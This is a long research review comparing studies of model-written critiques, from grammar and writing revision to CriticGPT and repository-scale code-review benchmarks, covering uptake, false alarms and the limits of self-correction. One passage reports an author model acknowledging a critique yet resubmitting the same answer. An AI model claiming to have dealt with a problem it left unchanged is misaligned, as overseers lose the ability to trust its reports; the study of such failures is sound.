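### Changing only the message

In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer for Chinese grammar correction. The author, Qwen3-8B, corrects a sentence, the reviewer compares the correction with the original, and the author revises once. In a typical critique, the reviewer explains that "we need only" states a sufficient condition where the sentence needs a necessary one, and suggests "only if" instead. In one variant, the author received only "Incorrect; please try again" when the trained reviewer rejected its correction. In another, the reviewer was an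 untrained copy of Qwen3-8B.

| Feedback | Author's edits that were right | Needed edits made | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 22.7% | 11.5% | 19.0 |
| Critique from the untrained reviewer | 20.4% | 8.4% | 15.9 |
| "Incorrect; please try again" | 20.1% | 14.1% | 18.5 |
| Full critique from the trained reviewer | 47.6% | 42.2% | 46.4 |

F0.5 combines the two percentages and gives more weight to the first. The bare rejection made the author edit more, but most of the extra edits were wrong. The untrained reviewer's critiques did more harm than the bare rejection, so detail doesn't help when the criticism is poor.

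Much of the 27-point gain probably came from knowledge of the task that the author model lacked. The reviewer was trained on critiques written by a larger model that could see the correct sentences. Chang and colleagues kept only the critiques from which a Qwen3-8B author model produced exactly the correct sentence, so the reviewer learned to write instructions that this author model could follow. When the author model had itself been trained on grammar data from the same sources, the full critique raised its score only from 52.5 to 54.5. The critiques also include the suggested wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the fix.

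The gains were smaller in open-ended writing. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 1,000 writing tasks. The first drafts scored 72.33 on average, and only the feedback differed between conditions:

| Feedback | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None, just an instruction to improve the draft | +0.97 |
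| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A detailed critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique of this draft by gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| A critique of this draft by the specially trained reviewer | +2.78 |

The mismatched critiques came from the specially trained reviewer, so they had the same style and level of detail as the best ones. Their poor result is good evidence that the author used the content of the matched critiques rather than just responding to detailed feedback. A second attempt alone accounted for about a third of the best result. The much larger gpt-oss-120B, which had no special training for this job, added only half a point to that.

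In 2023 Madaan and colleagues made a similar comparison using models that reviewed their own work. For code, specific feedback might be "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", while generic feedback might be "Improve the efficiency of the code".

| Task | Author | No feedback | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | ChatGPT | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | ChatGPT | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |
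| Inventing acronyms | GPT-3.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

The code score is the percentage of programs the model made faster, and the other two scores come from preference judgements. Specific feedback scored highest on all three tasks, but for acronyms, generic feedback produced over two-thirds of the gain that specific feedback did. These models are several generations old, so the ordering is more informative than the size of the differences.

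A bare verdict can also help if it gives the author model information it couldn't work out itself. In mathematics, Madaan and colleagues found almost no benefit from self-review, but a gain of over five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Pointing out where a mistake is may also help. Tanveer cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, in which models had difficulty finding logical mistakes but corrected them reliably when told where they were.

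### Changing what a model learns

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to criticize answers and revise them. Given a question, an answer and a scoring criterion, it writes a score, a reason for the score, a suggested change and an improved answer, in that order. For example, the reason might be that the answer ignores a constraint, and the suggestion might be to add a step applying it before the conclusion. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with different parts of this output missing, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each rewritten answer was better than the original.

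| What the model learned to write | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion and new answer | 73.54% |
| The same without the reason | 60.48% |
| The same without the suggestion | 61.57% |
| New answer only | 62.35% |

Removing the suggestion lowered performance by 12 points, which supports recommending a fix, but the suggestion and the reason may be useful only together. Removing the reason lowered performance by 13 points, and a model that wrote only one of the two did no better than a model that wrote neither. The model that wrote them also wrote the new answer, so they served as its working notes. A separate author might use a reviewer's suggestion differently. GPT-5 had also written the training examples, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

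*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes CriticOPD, a training method in which a larger teacher model helps a small student model learn mathematics. When the student gets a problem wrong, the teacher lists the errors in its solution. The student receives this feedback, keeps its work up to the last error and rewrites the rest. The teacher then scores the new text token by token, and the student learns from those scores. In the final tests, the student receives no feedback.

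The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The accuracy figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Feedback during training | Accuracy in the final tests |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57% |
| Critique only | 53.72% |
| Generic: the solution contains errors, so check and redo it | 53.11% |
| Correct answer only | 48.67% |
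| Standard training, with no critique or rewriting | 50.18% |

The researchers report that accuracy was 1.46 points lower with generic feedback than with feedback that included the correct answer. Critique without the answer beat generic feedback by only 0.61 points in a single training run, and the researchers say that differences below about 0.5 are comparable to the variation between runs. The student given generic feedback also kept part of the critique's benefit, because it still restarted from the last error the teacher had found.

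The student did worse when given only the correct answer than it did with standard training. The researchers think it learned to state the given answer without working out how to reach it. A fix without a diagnosis may fail in the same way, although a final answer to a mathematics problem is easier to copy than most fixes.

### Uptake

Some author models act on a correct finding better than others. Kim and colleagues gave the same draft and critique to smaller and larger author models, and a model judge rated how faithfully each revision followed the critique. On a ten-point scale, the larger models scored 1.0 to 1.8 points higher for following the critique, and their revisions improved the draft by 0.3 to 0.6 points more. The larger models might have improved the draft more even without a critique, so the ratings for following it are more direct evidence of how well a model acts on criticism.

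Using a larger reviewer helped much less. In five comparisons with the author held fixed, the judge always rated the larger reviewer's critiques higher. But the author followed them less faithfully in two comparisons and about equally well in the other three, and the extra improvement never exceeded 0.15 points.

In one task, a martial-arts story, an 8-billion-parameter reviewer asked for a former rival and a stronger mentor, and the author largely made those changes. A 32-billion-parameter reviewer proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher (9.0 against 8.3), but the author adopted only isolated parts of it and scored 3.5 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 with the smaller reviewer. Kim and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

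They also trained reviewers to help particular author models. During training, a judge saw the draft, critique and revision together, and rewarded critiques that identified a real weakness, that the author model followed, and that improved the intended part. They then trained Qwen3-8B on revisions guided by the reviewers' critiques. Its writing score rose by 3.63 points with a reviewer trained to help Qwen3-8B itself, compared with 2.75 for one trained to help a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 2.29 for one trained to help Llama-3.2-3B. The benefit of training a reviewer for one author model therefore carries over only partly to another.

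Whether a model acts on criticism also depends on how the system delivers it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two systems on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the first, a pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an author solves it, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back. In the second, a group discussion, three models criticise and revise a shared answer, and all three must approve it before submission.

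The pipeline's reviewer was more precise. Of its warnings, 86.1% pointed to a real error, compared with 64.4% in the discussion. But after a correct warning, the pipeline changed its answer only 33.6% of the time, against 93.5% for the discussion. The pipeline also solved fewer problems, 85.2% against 89.2%. Treating each published rate as a rate per warning gives the following rough picture for 100 warnings:

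| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 86 | 64 |
| Answers changed after a correct warning | 29 | 60 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 4 | 18 |
| False warnings | 14 | 36 |
| Right answers changed after a false warning | 1 | 10 |

Even if every right answer that changed became wrong, the discussion would gain about eight answers per 100 warnings and the pipeline about three. Uptake doesn't explain the whole difference, since about 31% of the changed answers became right in the discussion, compared with about 15% in the pipeline. The approval rule also inflates the discussion's uptake, because an answer can't go forward if one model objects.

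One advantage of low uptake is that the author also ignores bad advice. The pipeline kept 92% of the correct answers that its reviewer wrongly flagged, and the discussion kept 71%. In Tanveer's experiment, too, the author avoided most of the harm from false rejections by ignoring them. A team should therefore check the reviewer's precision before making the author more likely to follow its advice.

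Yang and colleagues tried two ways to make the pipeline's author more responsive to critiques. When they required it to acknowledge each one, uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The author could acknowledge a critique and still resubmit the same answer. When they instead placed the critique directly in the author's working context, the pipeline solved 86.3% of problems, slightly more than the original. Higher uptake can't explain that improvement, because uptake was still only 22.7%. A smaller test with Gemma 3 models showed the same split between precision and uptake, but a different ranking of the systems by accuracy.

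The acknowledgement result suggests that software should check whether the relevant part of the work has changed, rather than accept the author's statement that it has dealt with the problem. If the author disagrees with a finding, it can give a reason for somebody to check.

Supplying a fix doesn't guarantee that it will be used, either. In one of the pipeline's runs, the reviewer worked out a corrected final answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one.

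### The case against recommending a fix

A reviewer can diagnose a problem correctly and recommend the wrong repair. In the file-path example, an author that copied CriticGPT's recommended function might mark the symlink finding as resolved while the vulnerability remained. The reviewer would then be checking code it had proposed, and some models are more likely to approve their own mistakes.

Finding an error and repairing it are also different abilities. CriticOPD took 85 wrong student solutions to problems that the teacher model could usually solve, cut them off at different points and had the teacher continue. The teacher was right 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of a faulty solution, and 35% of those continuations ended in the student's own wrong answer. When the teacher instead listed errors in the same unfinished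 solutions, about three-quarters of the errors it named were real, according to another model that had the correct answer. That proportion hardly changed as the teacher's success at continuing fell.

A reviewer that writes its fix by continuing from faulty work may repeat the fault it has just identified. To avoid this, it could derive the fix from the original requirement, then compare it with the author's version.

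A third objection is that the reviewer may drift into solving the problem. Huang and Yang tell their proof reviewer to act as a verifier, "NOT a solver", and forbid it to correct errors or fill gaps. They don't explain the rule, but there are good reasons for it. A reviewer that works out a missing step itself may then judge the proof as if it included that step. Solving also takes effort that the reviewer could use to check the remaining steps.

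In Huang and Yang's system, the reviewer lists problems in a proof, an optional step removes mistaken ones, and the model that wrote the proof revises it. If that model disagrees with a finding, it is encouraged to rewrite the passage so that the next reader won't misunderstand it. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models. But Huang and Yang never compared it with a version whose reviewer could suggest repairs, so its success is weak evidence for banning such suggestions.

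Recommended fixes can also keep a loop from ending when there are several good solutions. The grammar reviewer built by Chang and colleagues correctly noticed that a sentence was missing a phrase and suggested one. In later rounds it kept asking the author to switch between two acceptable phrases, equivalent to "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for". If it had only been able to report errors, it would have had nothing left to report after the first repair.

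However, leaving out the fix doesn't protect the author from a wrong diagnosis. In one of Tanveer's problems, which involved counting circles, the author had correctly answered 17. The reviewer argued that the number must be smaller, citing a real theorem that didn't justify the objection. That argument alone led the author to change its answer to 7.

### When to give a patch, a direction or no fix

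These objections, which are mostly about how a fix can go wrong, don't outweigh the evidence that authors benefit from specific guidance. The trained grammar reviewer, whose critiques included suggested wording, more than doubled its author's score. Neither it nor CriticGen proves that the fix itself was responsible, but both are reasons to include a fix when the reviewer has good grounds for it. The form of the fix should depend on how much the reviewer knows and how many acceptable solutions there are.

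A patch, meaning the exact replacement text or code, suits a small, local change whose result is easy to check, such as correcting a misspelled variable name or a wrong comparison sign. It is also more useful to a weak author, which may be unable to turn an explanation into a correct change. After applying a patch, the author should still rerun the test that exposed the problem and the tests that passed before.

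A direction is safer if several designs would work or the repair affects parts of the system that the reviewer hasn't read. For the file-path problem, the reviewer could write "resolve links first, then compare whole directory names" and leave the choice of functions to the author. The CriticOPD teacher's instructions are a good model. For each error, the teacher must quote the faulty sentence and explain in two or three sentences what is wrong and what to do instead, describing "the method, not the result". A direction should still be small enough for the author to carry out, which the redesign of the martial-arts story was not.

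The reviewer should give no fix when the right behaviour is unclear, as in the format of Paina and colleagues. If a requirement is ambiguous, a reviewer that proposes a patch silently chooses one interpretation, and the person who wrote the requirement should make that choice. Similarly, if a proof has a missing step that may be false, the reviewer should write "the proof uses this lemma without justification" rather than "prove the lemma", so that the author can look for another proof if the lemma is false.

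The reviewer can settle the diagnosis before it writes any fix. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for reviews of scientific papers. Their model first states what is wrong, without saying how to repair it, or returns nothing if the paper doesn't support the criticism. In a separate step, it suggests what to change, where, how, and what the change should achieve. They report that the suggestions were better and matched the diagnoses more closely than when a model wrote both together. They scored the suggestions, not the revised papers, so it is still unknown whether authors would produce better papers this way. Diagnosing first also lets a code or proof reviewer report a problem it doesn't know how to fix.

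## Do model reviewers catch errors that authors and human checkers missed?

Model reviewers often catch errors that authors and human checkers missed. In a 2026 test on open-source software, the best model reviewer found 64% of a set of bugs that both the author and the human reviewers had overlooked. It also reported several other problems in each change, but nobody measured how many of those were real, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

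### CriticGPT

The CriticGPT experiment by McAleese and colleagues set the pattern for this research. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters were missing errors that a critic might point out.

Researchers trained CriticGPT on code with known bugs. Contractors added a subtle bug to each of a set of programs written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. One program had to return n separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to `[[]] * n`, which returns the same list n times, so a change to one list changes them all. Contractors also had an existing critic look for each bug, and aimed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

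The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. In its summary of the work, OpenAI points out that contractors could easily tell whether a critique had caught the bug because they had inserted it themselves. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and the critic learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters agree less about a critique when they have no known bug to check it against.

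In the main test, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed programs with inserted bugs. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than the contractors. The paper gives the catch rates only in charts, which show the models catching roughly 70% to 80% of the bugs.

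McAleese and colleagues say the contractors had a lower catch rate mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular library and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers say some people could surely beat these models, so the result describes typical paid reviewers rather than the best ones.

### Why inserted and natural bugs give different answers

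The researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, meaning mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and a rater had already noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons, compared with more than 80% for inserted bugs. These figures measure preference, which style can influence, rather than the share of bugs caught.

A person had already caught every natural bug in the set, so these were easier for people to find. The inserted bugs were harder to find and usually more severe, but contractors had chosen them partly because a model sometimes missed them, which makes the test harder for models too.

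Because CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs, it learned to leave out types of error that were rare among them. In its basic form, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, although it also made fewer false claims. A team that tests a reviewer only with planted faults could therefore overestimate how well it will catch the author's real mistakes.

Neither set contains natural errors that people had missed. To look for those, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who worked without critiques gave "flawless" answers a similarly low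 rating 6% of the time.

CriticGPT therefore found hundreds of errors that the first rater had missed, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a confident critique may have persuaded some raters. About three-quarters of the flags didn't lead to a much lower rating.

A model's critiques did not significantly help contractors judge harder code, when they had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution from a pair of competition programs. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, and the critic had only one attempt to find what was wrong.

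### False findings, teams and the search method

The models reported nitpicks and nonexistent bugs much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In its review of the file-path function, for example, CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task required nothing else.

In another part of the study, contractors edited CriticGPT's draft critiques. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented problems but were no more comprehensive, which suggests that the contractors mainly filtered its findings and did little searching for errors themselves.

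The researchers could also adjust the balance between coverage and false findings with a method called Force Sampling Beam Search. A critique consists of passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. The software starts a new quotation, which forces the critic to comment on another passage, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and extends each in the same way. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the software picks the one with the highest value of

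reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

Raising λ favours longer critiques, and therefore coverage over precision. McAleese and colleagues tried settings that averaged two to five quoted passages per critique, and the standard version of CriticGPT averaged four. They don't know which setting would be best for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers.

### Bugs that got past human review

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code, but current reviewers can search a whole repository. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten such reviewers on CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contains one known bug. Human reviewers pointed out half of these bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half got through and were reported and fixed later.

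For the second half, the researchers started from the later fix, used the project's history to find the pull request that had last changed the faulty lines, and had a model check whether that pull request had introduced the bug. They examined 40 of the final tasks by hand, and 37 contained a concrete defect that a reviewer could have detected from the material available.

The reviewer received the repository, the change and its description, but wasn't told there was a bug. It ranked its findings by severity. Three model judges then decided by majority vote whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

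| Reviewer model | Caught, of bugs people had found | Caught, of bugs people had missed | Average findings per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 5.8 to 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.7 to 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 2.7 to 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 to 3.2 |

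The bugs in the third column are the most relevant here, because both the author and the human reviewers had missed them. Even the cheapest model in the table, at about 24 cents per review, found nearly a quarter of them.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark. By design, people had already found half of these bugs, and the model catches 64.2% of the rest. The figure assumes that people would search just as carefully with the model's help and would act on every correct finding. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed.

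The Claude Opus models' average catch rate across both halves rose from 47.7% for the February model to 71.9% for the July model. Much of that gain came from longer lists of findings. When only the top finding counts, the averages are about 36% and 42%. Claude Opus 5 reported more than twice as many problems per change as Opus 4.6, but the researchers didn't measure how many of the extra ones were false. The lists were well ordered, with 89% of the bugs found across the models appearing among the top three findings.

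The reviewers' detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. These repositories were certainly not in the models' training data, whereas the open-source ones may have been.

A similar but weaker report about the Linux kernel comes from a reader's comment on the news site LWN, *False positive identification rate*. Paf (2026) writes that a review tool called Sashiko caught about 50% of the bugs in patches that had passed human review and later needed a fix.

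### More bugs found, more noise

*CR-Bench*, from March 2026, measures the trade-off between finding bugs and producing noise. The researchers traced known bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then compared two ways of reviewing 174 of these pull requests. In the first, the model read the change once and listed the problems. In the second, based on the *Reflexion* method, it went back over its list several times and looked for bugs it had missed. A model judge classed each comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise.

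| Model and method | Known bugs found | Comments that were useful | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 83.6% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated search | 32.8% | 66.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 74.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated search | 27.6% | 47.7% | 0.9 |

The repeated search found more bugs with both models but also raised the proportion of noise. With GPT-5-mini, more than half the comments became useless. The researchers suggest that the smaller model had difficulty concluding that nothing was left to report.

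In November, the same team's *CR-Bench-v2* reached a different result. It tested four models and averaged the verdicts of three judges. Repeated search raised both the share of known bugs found and the share of useful comments for every model. The gain in bugs found was statistically significant in 8 of 12 combinations of model and judge, none of them involving GPT-5.2. The trade-off reported in March is therefore not inevitable, but the smaller GPT-5-mini still made less useful comments overall. With repeated search, it found as many known bugs as GPT-5.2 (about a third), but its share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

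A reviewer whose comments are mostly useful can still miss most bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 pull requests in which human reviewers asked for a substantive change and 500 in which they didn't. It excludes pull requests with problems that people missed and later fixed, so it can measure how often a model agrees with human reviewers, but not whether it finds what they overlook.

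With the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23% of the requested changes, and 17% of its comments matched one. GPT-5 found 36% overall and 65% of the changes that affected the software's behavior, but only about 15% of its comments matched a requested change. These models are now old. Precision was low partly because the scoring counted any comment that no human reviewer had made as false, even if it was right.

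### Why scores differ so much

The best reviewers found about a third of the known bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* and 72% in CRBugBench. The *CR-Bench-v2* reviewers couldn't run code or use tools, while the CRBugBench reviewers could explore the repository and run programs. The two studies also used different models. Scores from separate benchmarks therefore can't establish which of two reviewers is better.

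The list of known bugs is almost always incomplete. In the March experiment, the list had one bug per pull request. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's one-pass comments matched the listed bug, although a model acting as judge rated 84% of them useful. Paina and colleagues found the same problem when models searched whole codebases. The best model found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, although most of the models' findings were real. Precision measured against a list of known bugs is therefore a lower limit, provided the judges match findings to bugs correctly.

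Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching a bug. Greptile (2025), which sells a code reviewer, counted a bug as caught only if the tool explicitly identified the faulty code. The judges in *CR-Bench-v2* could also accept a comment that "relates to" the same issue. Even with the same definitions, three experienced developers sometimes disagreed when sorting 60 comments into hits, valid suggestions and noise, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

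These choices leave a vendor plenty of room to favour its own product, even unintentionally. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026) surveyed published vendor benchmarks and found that each vendor came first in its own. Jai discloses working for DeepSource, another vendor with its own benchmark.

Greptile's reviewer caught 82% of the bugs in the company's own test of 50 pull requests, but it scored 45% when a competitor, Augment Code, ran an evaluation on the same five repositories. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 50 bugs the statistical uncertainty around 82% runs from about 69% to 90%. Augment Code had "expanded and corrected" the dataset, and each company applied its own scoring rules.

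Qodo, a third vendor, had a model insert 580 problems into 100 real pull requests. A model may plant faults that models easily recognise, and Jai notes there is no evidence that the planted faults resemble the bugs people write. For all these reasons, vendors' rankings are poor evidence about which product is best. A comparison of two reviewers is more trustworthy if an outsider runs both on the same changes, with the same judge.

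### Reviewers in daily use

Companies that use model reviewers on their own code can't calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the code contains. They report what people did with the findings instead.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI. When it comments, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. These rates are an imperfect measure of how often the reviewer is right, because an author may make a harmless edit to close the discussion or leave a real but minor problem alone.

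As a reviewer, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

Anthropic reports that its reviewer finds problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines (7.5 problems on average) and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. It once flagged a single changed line that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer fixed it before the merge and later said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

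Engineers at Anthropic mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure, which looks far worse, because the two companies measure different things. Engineers can also ignore a comment they think is wrong without marking it, so the true share of false findings may be higher. Both companies sell the reviewers their figures describe.

### What a false alarm costs the reader

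Every finding takes time to check, whether or not it is true. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing a finding to a person as

p·S − V − (1 − p)·F,

where p is the chance that the finding is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the further damage if it is a false alarm. The value is positive when

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose a finding takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 5. If missing a real bug would mean losing two hours later, the finding is worth showing when its chance of being correct is above 15/125, or 12%. A comment suggesting a clearer variable name that would save only 5 minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right. How many false alarms to accept in order to catch more faults depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, so a security team should accept many more than someone working on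 a personal notebook.

OpenAI gave up some coverage for precision because people stop using a noisy reviewer. Cloudflare's developers had learned to ignore speculative warnings. A reviewer can be less precise if another model checks its findings, since a false alarm then uses computing time rather than a person's attention.

False alarms can also distract from more serious faults. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier controlled study in which model-written reviews changed where expert developers looked. The reviews helped them find more low-severity issues, but no more high-severity ones, and didn't save them time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

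Zeng and colleagues read 100 false alarms to find their causes. In 48, the model did not account for the surrounding code. For example, it warned that a line could fail if a variable had the wrong type, although code a few lines earlier in the same change had set that type. Another 17 flagged a change as risky just because it was large, 16 were too vague to act on, and 13 flagged something that was normal practice in the project. Most of these errors came from missing context, which a reviewer with access to the repository can look up before reporting anything.

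### Medicine, law and language

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested whether models could find errors in long written answers, mostly outside programming. Experts had marked what was wrong with each flawed answer. A model received credit only if a second model judged that it had described the same error as the experts.

| Subject | Errors identified by the best model | Errors identified by experts |
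|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| US law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Lojban, an invented language | 86.6% | 86.7% |

The 34.4% comes from a single clinician, while the surgery result comes from a majority vote of three, so the number of people may explain some of the difference between those two rows. The table also uses the best of eight models for each subject, which slightly overstates the models' performance. Even so, the difference in the medical result is large, and models had made the errors in that set on their own.

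The best model did far worse on arguments about whether a program was correct when the argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. It found the flaw in 40% of these, and human experts found it in 26%. Reviewers who notice a wrong conclusion know to look for an earlier mistake, but these conclusions were right, so reviewers didn't have that clue. Flawed proofs of true theorems are hard to check for the same reason.

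### Faults that reviewers still miss

Reviewers have most trouble with faults that aren't visible in the changed lines. In CRBugBench, after adjusting for severity, size and several other factors, the odds of detection were 2.6 times higher for visible bugs than for bugs that required other files, knowledge of the project or a run of the program. Only 23% of the bugs in the company's private repositories were visible, against 46% in the open-source ones, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop in performance on the private repositories.

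A typical example is a change that is correct in its own file but breaks an assumption elsewhere. The reviewers could look for such assumptions, but some trusted a misleading description or code comment instead. They also seldom ran code. Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.7% of its steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%.

Timing bugs are probably even harder to catch. Suppose two requests to withdraw $80 arrive together, and each checks a balance of $100 before either deducts the money. Every line works when one request runs at a time, so a reviewer has to imagine the order of events, and an ordinary test may never reproduce that order. There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers catch such bugs. About 80% of the 174 bugs in *CR-Bench* are errors of logic or structure, which leaves only about 35 for the other categories. The reviewers found none of the memory bugs, but that result doesn't mean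 much with so few cases.

The researchers also removed bugs that a model judged undetectable from the change alone. Benchmarks built this way leave out many of the hardest faults, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of faults in a real system than they do on the benchmark.

Model reviewers are also weak at spotting missing requirements. In Zeng and colleagues' study, they found 19% of the major faults and missing features that had led people to reject pull requests, compared with 55% of logic errors. Omissions in coding agents' patches were similarly hard to catch.

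Reviewers also tend to stop too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the needed changes in pull requests that needed one, but only 9% in those that needed five or more. An author who fixes everything a reviewer lists can't assume the rest is sound, so a large change may need several separate reviews.

People and models miss different problems. In CRBugBench, people were better at finding problems that make code harder to maintain, while models were better at finding severe bugs and bugs that make software unreliable. Models were also less likely to catch a new bug in a bug fix, perhaps because their reviews focused on whether the fix worked.

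## Does adding a reviewer improve the final result, and which model should review?

Adding a separate reviewer usually improves the final result if the reviewer can test the work. Having a model only reread its own reasoning usually doesn't help. The best evidence comes from coding agents, where a cheap second model raised the share of tasks solved by about 4 to 10 percentage points on average. It is less clear which model should review, but the reviewer's ability and access to tools seem to matter more than which company developed it.

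### Early doubts about self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer the first time. They had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. Earlier papers had reported large gains from such loops, but those experiments used the known correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the loop both with and without using the correct answer to decide when to stop.

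| Model and test | First answer | After two self-reviews | Self-review that stops at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic word problems | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic word problems | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Every score fell without the known answers. The common-sense test is multiple-choice, and its wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider may just push it towards another option. The multiple-choice format also inflates this test's results in the last column, because a model told that its choice is wrong has fewer options left to guess from.

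The wording of the request also affected the score. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to report any serious problems, its arithmetic score fell from 91.5% to 88% after one round. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, the score fell only to 91%, a loss of one question in 200.

Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the *Self-Refine* experiments, in which a model had to write text containing a given list of words. Self-review had raised the score from 44 to 67, but the review prompt explained the task more clearly than the first prompt. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without any review, and adding the review lowered that to 75.1.

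Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself through prompting alone in general tasks. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or extensive training in giving feedback. It also worked on a few tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. They concluded that feedback was the bottleneck, since models could usually revise well once they had accurate criticism.

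Newer models seem to do less damage when they review their own work, but they still gain little. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, four models reviewed their own answers to 500 mathematics questions or 500 knowledge questions. Each model's score stayed within five questions of its score without review.

Models sometimes fail to correct their own errors even when they have the ability. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Tsui found in 2025 that models correct errors in text from other sources more readily than errors in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" prompted some of the missing corrections. Tsui traced the problem to training data that contains few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it.

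### Wrong answers revised into other wrong answers

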